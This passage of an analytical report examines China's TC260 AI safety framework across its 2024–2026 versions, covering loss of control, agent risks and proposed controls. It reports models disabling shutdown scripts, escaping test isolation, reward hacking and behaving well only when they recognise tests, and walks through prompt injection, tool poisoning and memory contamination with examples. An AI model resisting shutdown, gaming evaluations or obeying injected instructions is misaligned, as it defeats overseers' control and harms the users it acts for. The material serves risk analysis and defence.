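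The remedies became more specific too. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 had a new appendix on trustworthy AI that began with loss of control and required people to keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, for example when an agent tries to make more than 50 payments in a minute. One-click control lets a person stop the system at once. A circuit breaker protects better against fast failures because it doesn't depend on somebody watching the screen.

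In version 3.0, TC260 again acknowledges that AI may escape human control, and the contents page still lists the appendix on trustworthy AI. The News International reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI highlighted recursive self-improvement, agents and cyber threats from frontier models as risks that the new version addresses. Neither that article nor the Reuters story quotes version 3.0 on self-replication or power-seeking, so those terms can be attributed with confidence only to the 2024 and 2025 versions.

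### From a goal to resistance

Passages in the framework imply a path from an ordinary task to an AI that nobody can stop, though TC260 never sets it out in full. The table puts these passages in order and marks any step whose wording comes only from the earlier versions.

| Step | What TC260 describes | Status in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A model pursues a legitimate task or a higher test score | Observed |
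| Rule-breaking | It uses flaws in a test environment to get out of isolation | Observed |
| Access and resources | It enters outside systems; it may also take permissions and resources | Entry observed, the rest possible |
| Copying | It replicates itself (2024 and 2025 versions) | Possible |
| Resistance to correction | It disables a shutdown script or hides what it has done | Observed in individual models |
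| General loss of control | AI escapes human control | Possible |

The table lists resistance after copying, but resistance doesn't depend on copying, since a single model on one computer can disable a shutdown script. Copying makes resistance harder to overcome. If a model that resists shutdown is running on one machine, an engineer can cut the power. If it has started copies on 30 rented servers in several countries, she first has to find them and then persuade 30 owners to act. At roughly this point, *shikong* in the first sense becomes *shikong* in the second, which TC260 describes only as a possibility.

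The observed steps also come from separate cases. TC260 does not say that the models that disabled shutdown scripts were the ones that entered outside systems, or that any model went through the whole sequence. The cases show that several of the necessary abilities exist, and the text gives no reason to think that one system could not combine them.

Chinese specialists weigh the remaining steps differently. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, could lead to a loss of control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. That view is compatible with TC260's boxes, since a model can cheat on a test today even if a general loss of control is years away. Other Chinese researchers have tried to measure such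 risks. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China lists a technical paper that quantifies the risk of self-replication in AI agents.

### What a developer would do differently

The 2024 framework's six entries on models and algorithms did not mention models disobeying. It treated loss of control as a future ethical risk of AI applications and addressed the technical remedy to organizations using AI in key sectors, so a developer could agree with the passage without changing anything. By 2026, TC260 had an entry on disobedience alongside hallucination and injected instructions, which are ordinary problems for an engineering team.

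This ought to make a difference, because developers can test for a defect, whereas nobody knows how to test whether AI will one day try to seize control from humanity. For example, a developer can give a model 1,000 long tasks in an isolated environment, send a shutdown command in the middle of each, and count how often the model interferes. If it interferes four times, the developer can retrain it and run the test again. The developer can also move the shutdown control to a separate machine that the model has no permission to change, which helps whatever caused the interference.

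According to AI Safety in China, a 90-page report on agents that TC260 published before version 3.0 includes measures of this sort. The report deals mainly with everyday failures such as data leaks, but its remedies include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system.

A model that recognizes tests can make this count misleadingly low. Suppose the model in the example recognizes 900 of the 1,000 tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in them. All four interferences then come from the other 100 tasks. In ordinary use, where there are no tests to recognize, the model would interfere in about 4% of such cases, ten times the rate the developer measured.

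The checks that Chinese officials propose (self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators) could all produce the same misleading result if the model recognizes them as tests. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said, in a state television report that 央广网 republished, that the content, scope and scenarios of tests should change as the technology develops. That would help, particularly if some tests looked like ordinary work. A developer who took TC260's entry seriously would also be somewhat suspicious of a perfect score and keep monitoring the model after release.

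Retraining has a related weakness. If a developer punishes a model whenever it catches the model cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat in ways the developer won't detect, and the developer can't tell which from the next test. This is a reason to prefer external limits, such as restricted permissions, to assurances about the model's character.

It is uncertain how many companies would go to this trouble. The framework is voluntary, although the law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily. The entry and its box set no acceptable rate of failure, so a developer who finds four interferences in 1,000 runs must decide for itself whether to delay a release. There are some signs of interest in the problem. In October 2026 Concordia AI devoted part of a newsletter to how DeepSeek mitigates reward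 hacking, in which agents score well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. This is close to the third case in TC260's first box, but a month after the framework's release it is too early to credit the framework. In May, Concordia AI had reported in a headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while "Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates".

Treating loss of control as a defect also leaves out the danger described in the preface. A developer has good reason to fix a model that malfunctions by disabling its shutdown script, but a model that helps design a better successor is doing what the developer wants. TC260's entry gives Zhipu a good reason to check that its next model obeys a command to stop, but no reason to keep that model from training its successor.

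## The text: risks and controls for AI agents

Disobedience matters most in agents, which can act on a model's decisions. TC260 says in the preface that models have become better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complicated problems. Companies have used these abilities to build work assistants, personal assistants and phones with built-in agents, which are spreading quickly from a few specialist settings to the general public. According to a commentary in The Wire, China's "AI Plus" strategy calls for 70% adoption of agents across smart devices and public services by 2027, and 90% by 2030.

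### How a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

If a chatbot wrongly tells a clerk that the company hasn't paid a bill, the clerk can check the bank statement before doing anything. An agent that makes the same mistake may pay the bill a second time before the clerk notices.

The agent can do this because it holds credentials, such as the password to a mailbox or a digital key to a bank account. The model receives a goal and chooses a first step, say searching the mailbox for unpaid bills. Software around the model runs the search under the agent's account and returns the results as text. The model reads them and chooses the next step, repeating this loop until it judges the task complete. It may also save notes for later tasks.

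Small errors add up in such a loop. A hypothetical agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish only about 67% of its 20-step tasks without an error (0.98^20). A good agent will correct some of its mistakes, but often nobody reads what it does between steps, whereas a chatbot's user can read each answer before acting on it.

The loop also gives attackers more ways in. The user's instructions, a stranger's email and a tool's output all reach the model as text, and the model may follow a command in any of them. Wei Tao, chief technology security officer of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, told a computing conference in October 2026 that security people never worry about how wicked an agent is. He finds agents clever but naive and very easy to mislead (李, 2026, *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*). He warned that attackers could use an agent's knowledge bases, databases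 and tools as stepping stones.

At the October conference, Ren Kui of Zhejiang University listed nearly the same four kinds of agent risk as TC260: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. According to AI Safety in China, the committee's earlier 90-page report on agents started from the capabilities of perception, planning, memory and action, and identified 11 threats. Giving identity its own heading draws attention to a decision by the company deploying the agent, rather than a capability of the model. The company decides what the agent may do and in whose name.

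### Identity and permissions

An agent may call tools it has no right to use, carry out sensitive operations or open resources without permission. TC260 traces this risk to poor management of identities and permissions. An attacker may hijack the agent's credentials or impersonate someone, or the company may have authorized the agent to do too much.

Excessive authorization is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose a personnel department sets up an agent to schedule job interviews. The administrator is in a hurry and gives it her own account, which can also open the salary files. A job applicant sends an email containing a hidden instruction to attach the salary list to the reply. If the agent follows the instruction, the applicant receives the list. If the agent's account could open only the calendar, the agent couldn't send the list even if it followed the instruction.

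Ordinary software has credentials too, but a payroll program, for example, performs the same few operations every month. An agent chooses its operations as it runs, so it might use any permission it has. An administrator therefore has to consider everything the agent's account allows, not just what she expects the agent to do.

Impersonation becomes a bigger problem when agents deal with one another. For example, a factory's purchasing agent may negotiate with an agent that claims to represent a supplier. At the October conference, Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of China's police ministry, called for digital identities that make agents identifiable, verifiable and traceable. The factory could then check who runs the other agent, but not whether someone had misled it.

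### Reasoning and planning

An agent with exactly the right permissions can still use them badly. TC260 attributes this to limits in the design of the agent's reasoning, changes in its environment, or malicious interference. It says the agent may then misunderstand what the user intends, depart from the right path, or have its goal hijacked.

An agent can misunderstand its user. For example, a manager who tells it to "clear out the old customer files" may want them archived, but the agent deletes them. An agent can also be hijacked, which means that it understands its user but then follows someone else's instructions. An agent comparing hotel prices, for instance, may find an instruction hidden in a web page to book the most expensive room, and follow it.

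Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described a case that looks like a departure from the path. His student asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability in an isolated environment. Li reports that the agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data. The agent was pursuing its assigned goal, but outside the environment where it was supposed to work.

Misunderstandings and hijackings need different remedies. An agent can avoid some misunderstandings by asking the user a question before it deletes anything, but this does little against a hijacking that the agent hasn't detected.

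### Tools

The risks TC260 lists under tool use are tool hijacking, tool poisoning, contaminated tool responses, and overloaded resources. It does not define these terms, but most have fairly settled meanings among security engineers.

An agent usually chooses a tool by reading a short description of what the tool does. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides an instruction in that description. For example, the description of a free translation plugin may tell agents to send a copy of every document to a certain address before translating it. The agent reads the description every time, but the person who installed the plugin may never have read it. In a hijacking, the tool was safe when the company approved it, but an attacker later takes it over, perhaps through an update.

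A contaminated response is false data from a tool that the agent relies on. If a currency service gives an exchange rate that is ten times too high, an agent may transfer ten times too much money even if its own calculation is correct. Overload can happen without an attacker. An agent that gets an error message may repeat its request thousands of times and crash the company's shared booking system.

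In each of these cases, the model could be working as its developer intended, so a developer who tests only the model will miss these problems. The company that connects the tools has to test the model and tools together.

### Memory

TC260 says agents have short-term memory for the current context and long-term "vector" memory. Vector memory stores each note with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the agent can find notes on a similar subject even when the words differ. For example, a note about late deliveries might come up when the user asks about a missing parcel.

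The framework names four risks to an agent's memory: improper retention, distortion, contamination and theft. An agent that books travel may keep a guest's passport number long after the trip. An agent may also shorten "pay within 30 days unless the goods are damaged" to "pay within 30 days" and later pay for damaged goods. An attacker may plant a false note in the memory or steal all of it, including months of a company's business records.

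Memory contamination is especially hard to deal with because the harm can come long after the attack. An instruction injected into a single conversation has influence only until that conversation ends, but a false note in long-term memory can affect every later task on the same subject, perhaps weeks after the company has deleted the email that caused it. An investigator who looks only at the day of the loss will find that the agent followed its records correctly.

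### Controls from three ministries

TC260 sets out its technical measures for application risks on pages 16 to 19 of the Chinese edition. Its "Agentic AI risk management framework" is Appendix 2, on pages 37 to 45 in Chinese and 113 to 126 in English. The contents page lists only titles and page numbers, and neither 央广网 nor China Daily describes the measures in its coverage of the release. The controls below therefore come from other Chinese documents from 2026 and may differ from those in the appendix.

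The most important of these documents is the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, which the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued on 8 May 2026. The Opinions are a policy document, not a statute, although The Wire calls them a "statutory framework". Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains an English translation.

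The document calls for better ways to detect improper behaviour by agents, intervene in it, block it and recover from it. In the translation, the ministries ask for tools to be developed for these steps but do not require every developer to have them.

Suppose an agent that tidies a shared drive starts deleting 500 files a minute. Monitoring software detects the unusual rate, and an administrator pauses the agent. The system then withdraws the agent's permission to delete, and the company restores the files from a backup. All four steps can work because the deleted files are replaceable. Recovery is much harder once an agent has acted outside the company. For example, if it emails a patient's medical history to the wrong person, nobody can take the email back.

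The ministries also divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make by itself. In every case the user keeps the right to know and the final say. In its commentary, Geopolitechs asks how this would apply to actual products, such as an agent that could place orders, delete files, email customers or approve loans. The ministries leave it to others to sort such actions into the three groups.

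The user's final say is easy to understand when an agent asks first, but less so when the agent decides alone, since the user may learn of the decision only afterwards. Presumably the user can then stop the agent or reverse what it did. If so, a careful company would not let an agent make irreversible decisions alone, even small ones.

Several other measures correspond to the risks on TC260's list. The ministries call for permission management, behavioural rules built into agents, and records, possibly using blockchain, that let an investigator trace what an agent did. They want stricter security for extension tools and connections to outside services, and a system for sharing warnings about the supply chain. They also suggest exploring platforms where agents would have a registered digital identity and a declaration of what they can do, which is close to Yu Rui's proposal.

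### A guide with five levels

A month later, on 10 June, Xinhua's website Xinhuanet and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, published a more practical guide with other organizations. It covers assistant agents, the kind that help people with office work, government services, banking or health questions. Xinhuanet's announcement describes five levels of security:

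- L1, basic: the agent meets the industry's minimum compliance requirements.
- L2, advanced: it can withstand ordinary threats and keeps records for audit.
- L3, autonomous: it has protection over its whole life cycle against medium and fairly serious threats.
- L4, collaborative: it stays secure when it works with other agents, devices and organizations.
- L5, self-governing: it has several layers of defence and can resist advanced, persistent attackers.

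The names are slightly misleading, because "autonomous" and "self-governing" suggest how freely an agent acts, while the descriptions are about how well it withstands attack. A high level in the guide means that a product is well protected, whereas a high risk grade from TC260 means that a use is dangerous. One of the experts who worked on the guide said that buyers should match the two, so a hospital with a high-risk use should look for a high-level agent.

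The guide covers each stage of an agent's work: input, perception, decisions, memory, tools, execution and collaboration. The table lists the controls that Xinhuanet describes. The last column, which is this report's own addition, matches them to TC260's four risks.

| Stage | Control in the guide | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Defend against injected instructions and manipulated text, images or sound | Reasoning and planning |
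| Memory | Keep sessions separate, encrypt stored data and prevent tampering | Memory |
| Tool calls | Send calls through a gateway and grant the fewest permissions possible | Tools; identity and permissions |
| Execution | Isolate the agent and have a person review high-risk operations | Reasoning and planning |
| Collaboration | Verify the identity of other agents and monitor the group's behaviour | Identity and permissions |

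A tool gateway is a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. If the translation plugin's description contains an instruction to send documents to an unfamiliar address, the gateway can block the transfer because the address is not on the company's list of approved addresses, without having to detect whether the agent has been fooled.

The framework adds stricter rules for some fields. In financial services, a person must review every operation that moves money, and the company must be able to trace each transaction from start to finish. Medical advice from an agent must not replace a licensed doctor. AI agents used in government must keep data inside their own network, and their output must pass an ideological review.

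The drafting team advises companies to connect their assistants to a "trusted knowledge base" and presents the archive of Xinhua, Xinhuanet's parent news agency, as a good source. Xinhuanet therefore has an interest in this recommendation. An archive of checked news reports may well reduce invented facts, but an agent can't use it to check whether an email about a supplier's new bank account is genuine.

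### Who applies the controls, and when

Under version 3.0, companies are expected to build safety into the design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal of agents, 央广网 reported in September. On 1 July, the committee had already released a separate practice guideline for individuals and organizations that use agents. It covers assessing, deploying, operating and decommissioning them, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

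The personnel department with the interview agent would first assess what the agent could do with each permission. At deployment, the administrator would create an account with limited permissions. During operation, someone would read the logs and respond to warnings. Decommissioning is easy to forget, but a thief could use an unused agent's password if it still works, and the agent's memory may still hold the applicants' personal details.

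Controls are stricter for agents used in sensitive fields. Under the May opinions, the CAC and the sector's regulator decide where agents may work in these fields, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the ministries rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Geopolitechs expects an ordinary office agent to need mainly user authorization, privacy protection, logs and internal company controls, while a medical or judicial agent would also face audits and certification.

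Somebody also has to check that the controls work. The June guide proposes reviewing documents, inspecting settings, testing business functions and hiring people to attack the system. In July, engineers at the state-owned operator China Mobile proposed a more detailed scheme to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international body that writes internet standards. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out 55 metrics under four headings and combines static, dynamic and attack-and-defence tests. Inspecting the settings would show that the interview agent could open the salary files, but testers would need a simulated attack to find out whether it would send them to a stranger.

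### An example: the agent that pays invoices

This example is the author's own, with invented numbers. A company with 80 employees gives an agent access to its invoice mailbox and a bank account. The agent reads about 400 invoices a month, compares each with the company's order and pays it. One morning, a fraudster posing as a regular supplier sends an email saying that the supplier has changed banks. The email gives a new account number and has an invoice for 18,000 yuan attached.

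| Risk | What could go wrong | Control | What remains if the control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A thief steals the agent's key to the bank account | The key works only for suppliers on a list, up to 20,000 yuan a day | The thief can pay himself until the bank or the company cancels the key |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent treats the email about the new account as an instruction | Software outside the model holds the payment until a clerk phones the supplier on the old number | The fraudster gets 18,000 yuan, and the daily limit restricts further losses |
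| Tools | A faulty invoice reader turns 1,800 yuan into 18,000 | The gateway compares the amount with the order | The company overpays a real supplier and can ask for the money back |
| Memory | The agent saves the fraudster's account as the supplier's usual one | The agent can read the official list of accounts but cannot change it | Genuine invoices from that supplier also go to the fraudster |

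If the clerk forgets to phone, the size of the loss depends largely on how soon somebody notices. With a limit of 20,000 yuan a day, a company that checks its payments every evening can lose at most 20,000 yuan before it finds out. If it checks once a month, a fraudster could take 440,000 yuan over 22 working days.

The controls may be less independent than they look in the table. If the list of suppliers, the daily limit and the rule about phone calls are all settings that the agent's account can edit in one program, a single stolen password would defeat all of them. It would be safer for the bank to enforce the limit and for someone in accounts to keep the list, because an attacker would then have to deceive several people or break into several systems.

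It is unclear how strict the company would have to be. The May opinions put office work in the lighter tier, which suggests a self-assessment. The June guide calls for human review of high-risk operations, and a payment to a new account would surely count as one. The guide's rule that a person must review every movement of money applies to financial services, and this company might be in another industry. Under TC260's grading principle, the power to pay bills raises the agent's risk even in office work, as it did for the shop's chatbot.

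The company could also let the agent prepare payments but not release them. This would remove most of the danger in the first row of the table, since a stolen key could no longer move money. But a clerk would have to release 400 payments a month.

### Instructions without sharp edges

The company's first instruction to the agent might have been "pay our regular suppliers promptly". Most employees would understand that a regular supplier with a brand-new bank account calls for caution, but the instruction doesn't include this, and no list of exceptions would cover everything. According to 李, Wei Tao described this as a basic weakness of agents because they work mainly through natural language, whose ambiguity makes it hard to define exactly where control begins and ends. He urged particular care in finance and medicine. Xiao Yajun, who works on cybersecurity at Huawei, said the greatest challenge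 at present was keeping agents within set boundaries.

One Chinese answer is to set boundaries outside the agent's instructions. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic because they assume unlimited resources and permissions. People can impose hard limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and the power to shut a system down. For example, a bank can enforce a transfer limit of 20,000 yuan a day without having to interpret the word "promptly" in an agent's instructions.

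A hard limit is a good answer to part of the problem because it restricts how much an agent can spend, but it does not distinguish a correct payment of 18,000 yuan from a fraudulent one. It also works only if the agent cannot change it. TC260's own boxes describe models that disabled shutdown scripts and broke out of test environments, and agents broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. An agent may obtain more permissions than anyone intended, even though the experts are right that permissions are never unlimited.

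The story of the wiped computer could support either side of this argument. 李 takes it as proof that an agent may cross a boundary even when people have set up an isolated environment. But the agent evidently had access to the student's work computer. If the wording of the request was all that kept it in the isolated environment, a hard limit might have saved the data. The case is more worrying if the agent broke out of a properly closed environment.

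A speaker at the same conference proposed "four nots" for AI, under which it may plan but not rewrite its final goal, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, and use resources and tools but not expand its own resources or permissions. Engineers can enforce the limits on resources and permissions with quotas and access controls. The rule about goals is much harder to enforce because it is written in ordinary language and agents constantly set themselves smaller goals. For example, an agent that has to pay an invoice may decide that it first needs a login to the supplier's website. Whether that is still planning depends on how it gets the login.

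### When approval becomes routine

Human review can catch bad payments that the limits allow, but reviewers get tired. If the clerk in the example spends two minutes on each of the 400 invoices, she will need more than 13 hours a month, and nearly every payment she sees will be correct. After a few weeks she may approve each one in five seconds, and the company's records will still show that a person reviewed it.

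Some of the measures above would reduce this problem, though 李 doesn't quote any of the engineers at the conference discussing it. The ministries' three kinds of decision let an agent handle routine matters alone, and the June guide generally reserves human review for high-risk operations. The company might require approval only for payments above 5,000 yuan and for any payment to a changed account. If that leaves 60 payments a month to approve, the clerk can check them properly in two hours. A fraudster who learns the threshold could send invoices for 4,900 yuan, four of which fit under the daily limit, but the rule about changed accounts would still catch him.

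Hu Xia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory compared protection against agents' risks to a car's seat belt, to stress that technical safeguards and users' awareness matter equally. The comparison fits technical limits better than approval, because a fastened seat belt works even when the driver is distracted, while approval is useful only if the person giving it is paying attention.

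Yu Rui said that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, which must fall on the people, organizations or platforms behind it. In practice, a company might blame the clerk who clicked "approve", even if it had given her 400 payments to check and a summary written by the agent. That summary is a poor basis for her decision, because an agent that has accepted a fraudulent invoice as genuine will describe it as routine. She would be more likely to catch the fraud if the screen showed her the original email and the supplier's old account number next to the new one.

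## Comparing the 2024, 2025 and 2026 texts

The English edition of version 1.0, which TC260 published in 2024, does not contain the word "agent". It has 27 pages, while the English half of version 3.0 has about 80. But much of the later material was already in the 2024 text, and commentators have several times presented it as new.

### Part by part

The table's version 2.0 column draws mainly on accounts by SESEC, Geopolitechs, and Sheehan and Singer. In the version 3.0 column, everything below the row on risk families is based on the contents page.

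| Part | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Four | Adds one on preventing loss of control | Five, with new wording |
| Risk families | Inherent, application | Adds derivative | Same three; agents and embodied AI have their own groups |
| Technical countermeasures | 21, for two families | More specific, such as circuit breakers | A section for each of the three families |
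| Governance measures | Ten | Include safety assessment and shared risk databases | Five sections, one of them on a regulatory sandbox |
| Guidelines | 35 items for four kinds of reader | Over 30 items for four stages of a system's life | Same four stages |
| Appendices and grading | No appendix; a proposal to grade AI systems | Five risk levels; an appendix on trustworthy AI | Appendices on grading, agents and trustworthy AI |

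The guidelines changed more in arrangement than in number. The 35 items in the 2024 text (version 1.0) already included a way to return to an earlier version of a model and a warning to users about entering sensitive data. Geopolitechs contrasts the "general advice" of 2024 with more than 30 specific measures in 2025, but those measures include these same two.

The 2024 text had nine recommendations for users in "key areas", meaning government, critical infrastructure, and public health and safety. Since 2025, TC260 has arranged its advice by stage instead (development, deployment, operation and use). SESEC expects this to leave fewer gaps. The new arrangement suits a software company that builds a product and then runs it, but a hospital, which could use the key-areas list in 2024, now has to gather the advice that applies to it from several places. The contents page of version 3.0 has no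 heading for key areas.

TC260 may have kept the table of risks and remedies that appeared at the end of version 1.0. The contents page of version 3.0 doesn't list one, but the contents page of version 1.0 didn't either. If the table follows the guidance for users, as it did in 2024, it would take up some of the four pages that the guidance appears to fill.

### Version 1.0: thirteen risks in each family

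TC260 listed 26 risks in 2024, half of them inherent and half in applications. It divided the inherent risks among models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. It grouped the application risks under cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics.

The cyberspace risks included office workers pasting confidential documents into a chatbot and fake faces fooling a recognition system. TC260 classed failures in areas such as finance, energy and self-driving cars as real-world risks, along with crime and weapons. The two cognitive risks were "information cocoons", in which a service shows people only what suits their existing tastes, and "cognitive warfare", such as using fake videos and social media bots to interfere in another country's affairs.

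The ethical group was the least coherent. Its three entries covered discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide" between regions, upheaval in the traditional social order, and AI that tries to seize control from people. A biased lending program, a falling birth rate and a machine takeover have little in common as ethical problems, though inspecting a single product for faults would reveal neither of the last two.

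The remedies were also poorly matched to the risks. The closing table listed two measures against upheaval in the social order: checking data and outputs for discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in key sectors. Neither would help a bookkeeper whose job had disappeared.

### Version 2.0: a third family and five levels

In 2025 TC260 gave such wider effects their own category. SESEC lists pressure on resources and energy among the derivative risks, whereas the 2024 risk list did not include AI's environmental impact. Sheehan and Singer quote a concern that reliance on AI could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". They say TC260 also discussed emotional dependence on humanlike AI and the ethical risks of making biological and genetic information easier to obtain.

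The passage on jobs became much more direct. In 2024, TC260 wrote that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education", which might refer only to changing attitudes. In version 2.0, it predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" because labour would be worth less as a factor of production. A labour ministry could start planning from that prediction, but it would still need to know which jobs would be affected and when.

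Version 2.0 also shifted grading from AI systems to risks. The 2024 text proposed that officials grade systems by their features, functions and uses. In 2025 TC260 set out five levels of risk, which SESEC lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The difference matters when one system carries several risks. A hospital's triage system might pose a major risk of misjudging patients but, if it stores no patient data, a low risk of leaking it. A single grade for the system would hide the low risk, and the hospital might spend money protecting data that the system doesn't store.

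Under the older approach, TC260 wanted developers to register systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" exceeded a threshold. One advantage was that officials could check computing power before anyone decided how to use the model. Two of the three grading factors that TC260 adopted in 2025, application and scale, are hard to assess until someone has a use in mind.

Sheehan and Singer find the grading scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 left regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme, and ten days after the release it invited organizations to help draft a formal standard.

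### Open models and weapons

The 2024 text mentions open source only once, and favourably. TC260 wanted the industry to share AI technology "under open-source terms" to make the supply chain more secure. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which the Chinese government had generally supported.

They pick out two of these risks. One is that defects in an open model spread to every product built on it. The 2024 text already covered this in an entry on "model reuse", although TC260 had not connected it with open source. The other is that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", which seems to have been new.

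Version 2.0 proposed better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Assessment is a reasonable remedy for inherited defects, since a bank can test an open model before building on it. But a fraudster who trains a model to write scam messages wants it to be harmful and has no reason to have it assessed.

TC260 apparently returned to the problem in 2026. In the transcript that 华侨网 published, the state television interviewer said version 3.0 sets out prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models. Clear prohibitions would at least help honest companies know what they must not do, but would do less to stop people who already intend to break the law.

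Version 2.0's coverage of weapons was also less new than it looks. TC260 had warned in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sheehan and Singer include the misuse of these weapons in what they call a significant evolution in the risks covered by version 2.0. The countermeasure they quote from that version, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets, also appears in version 1.0 in nearly the same words.

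The explanation of the danger did change. In 2025, TC260 wrote of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to weapons. Here the phrase refers to the spread of dangerous knowledge, not a machine disobeying. TC260 also warned that terrorists might obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

This weakens the old countermeasure. If a developer removes every paper on nerve agents from the training data, a user can still connect the model to a folder of such papers and ask it to explain them. The model needs only a general knowledge of chemistry, which no developer would want to remove. Version 1.0 also included tracing what people use a system for, which might help more because a provider could notice such questions. That works only if the questions pass through the provider's computers, which they don't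 when someone runs an open model on their own computer.

Xinhua's notice on version 3.0 doesn't mention weapons, but it is three paragraphs long and names no individual risk.

### The appendix on trustworthy AI

TC260 added the "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI" in 2025. The first principle, which Sheehan and Singer quote, is that humans should make the final decisions at critical stages.

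In its 2024 advice to users, TC260 asked only those in key areas to keep AI under human control. The 2025 appendix made this a general principle, so it would also cover, for example, a property company whose AI decides which tenants to evict. The principle's effect depends largely on which stages count as critical. If the company treats only the final eviction notice as critical, a manager may sign it without seeing how the AI chose the tenant.

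Hong Yanqing, who wrote an explainer on version 2.0, gave a diplomatic reason for the vocabulary, telling China Daily that China was aligning itself further with international norms and responding to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good". Governments that share these concepts can still disagree about their content, for example about whether a trustworthy chatbot should discuss banned political subjects.

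The appendix keeps its English title on the contents page of version 3.0. It now comes last and takes up two pages of the Chinese text.

### What changed in 2026

The clearest additions are the separate groups for agents and embodied AI and the appendix on managing agents. In 2024, self-driving cars and AI diagnosis shared one entry with finance, energy and telecommunications. Embodied AI now has four entries. The single entry on cyberattacks, which covered criminals who use AI to crack passwords or send phishing emails, has become a group that also covers attacks nobody ordered.

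TC260 has also added explanatory boxes that refer to industry reports and tests. The 2024 text described what AI might do without citing any incident. The warnings are now easier to dispute because readers can question specific cases. For example, they can ask which model disabled its shutdown script and under what instructions, although TC260 doesn't provide those details.

In version 1.0, a sandbox was only a place for developers to test models. Version 3.0 gives regulatory sandboxes their own section in the governance chapter, under a heading that calls for them to be "flexible, dynamic, and controllable". In the fourth principle, TC260 previously promised to support open platforms for cooperation in general, but now names the World AI Cooperation Organization.

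TC260 has separated models from algorithms and moved hallucination from fifth place to first. Explainability, which came first in 2024, now opens the group on algorithms. The entries on unreliable safety mechanisms, disobedient models, synthetic data and false statements about people have no counterparts in version 1.0, though some may have first appeared in the 2025 version.

In 2024, TC260's entry on export controls covered the risk of losing supplies of chips, software and tools. Version 3.0 adds services. A Chinese company that rents a foreign model over the internet could suddenly lose access to it, whereas one that had bought foreign chips could keep using them.

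The English edition of version 1.0 says that certain countries "may" use coercive measures, while the Chinese text of version 3.0 says that they do. The difference could reflect a harder line, or a translator may have softened the 2024 sentence. Only a comparison of the two Chinese texts could settle the matter.

The 2026 text omits some earlier wording. The statement before the principles no longer includes a pledge to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", although the first principle still protects national security. The entry on bias no longer names ethnicity, religion, nationality or region. Intellectual property appeared twice among the inherent risks in 2024 but is no longer listed there, though TC260 may intend to cover it with the requirement that training data come from lawful sources.

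Omissions like these are weak evidence of a change of mind. For example, the preface to version 3.0 doesn't name the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the first version was written to carry out, but Xinhua's notice, published the same day, begins its account of the framework's history with the initiative.

### One new theme a year?

In the television interview that 华侨网 transcribed, the law scholar Wen Yuheng said the first version concentrated on inherent and application risks. The second, he said, paid further attention to derivative risks, including those to employment and ethics, and proposed principles for trustworthy AI. He said the third focused on agents, whose rise he dated to the end of 2025.

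Wen's summary is right about the headings but only partly right about the content. Version 1.0 already had a group called "ethical risks", mentioned employment and described AI competing with people for control. In 2025 TC260 gave these subjects more prominence and expanded them. Someone who read only Wen's summary might think Chinese experts started worrying about human control a year later than they did.

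Agents don't fit Wen's scheme perfectly either. Geopolitechs lists the development of models into agents among the changes that prompted version 2.0, which is earlier than Wen dates it. Version 3.0 still emphasizes agents much more, so Wen's description of that version is more accurate than his description of version 2.0.

TC260 called for a "whole-process, all-element governance chain" on the second page of version 1.0, which also had entries on data, algorithms and supply chains. Other summaries have presented this broad scope as new in later versions. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, wrote that version 2.0 had moved from "a static list of risks" to governance over the full life cycle. A year later, 央广网 reported that version 3.0 had widened its scope from a single technical stage to the whole process, including data, algorithms, models, applications and supply chains.

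Geopolitechs makes two similar mistakes. It says the first version had three types of risk, when it had two, and it presents cooperation through the United Nations, APEC, the G20 and BRICS as a step forward in 2025, when all four were already in the tenth governance measure of the 2024 text. The analysis is useful and these errors are small, but they make the framework's development look tidier than it was.

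### Attention and priorities

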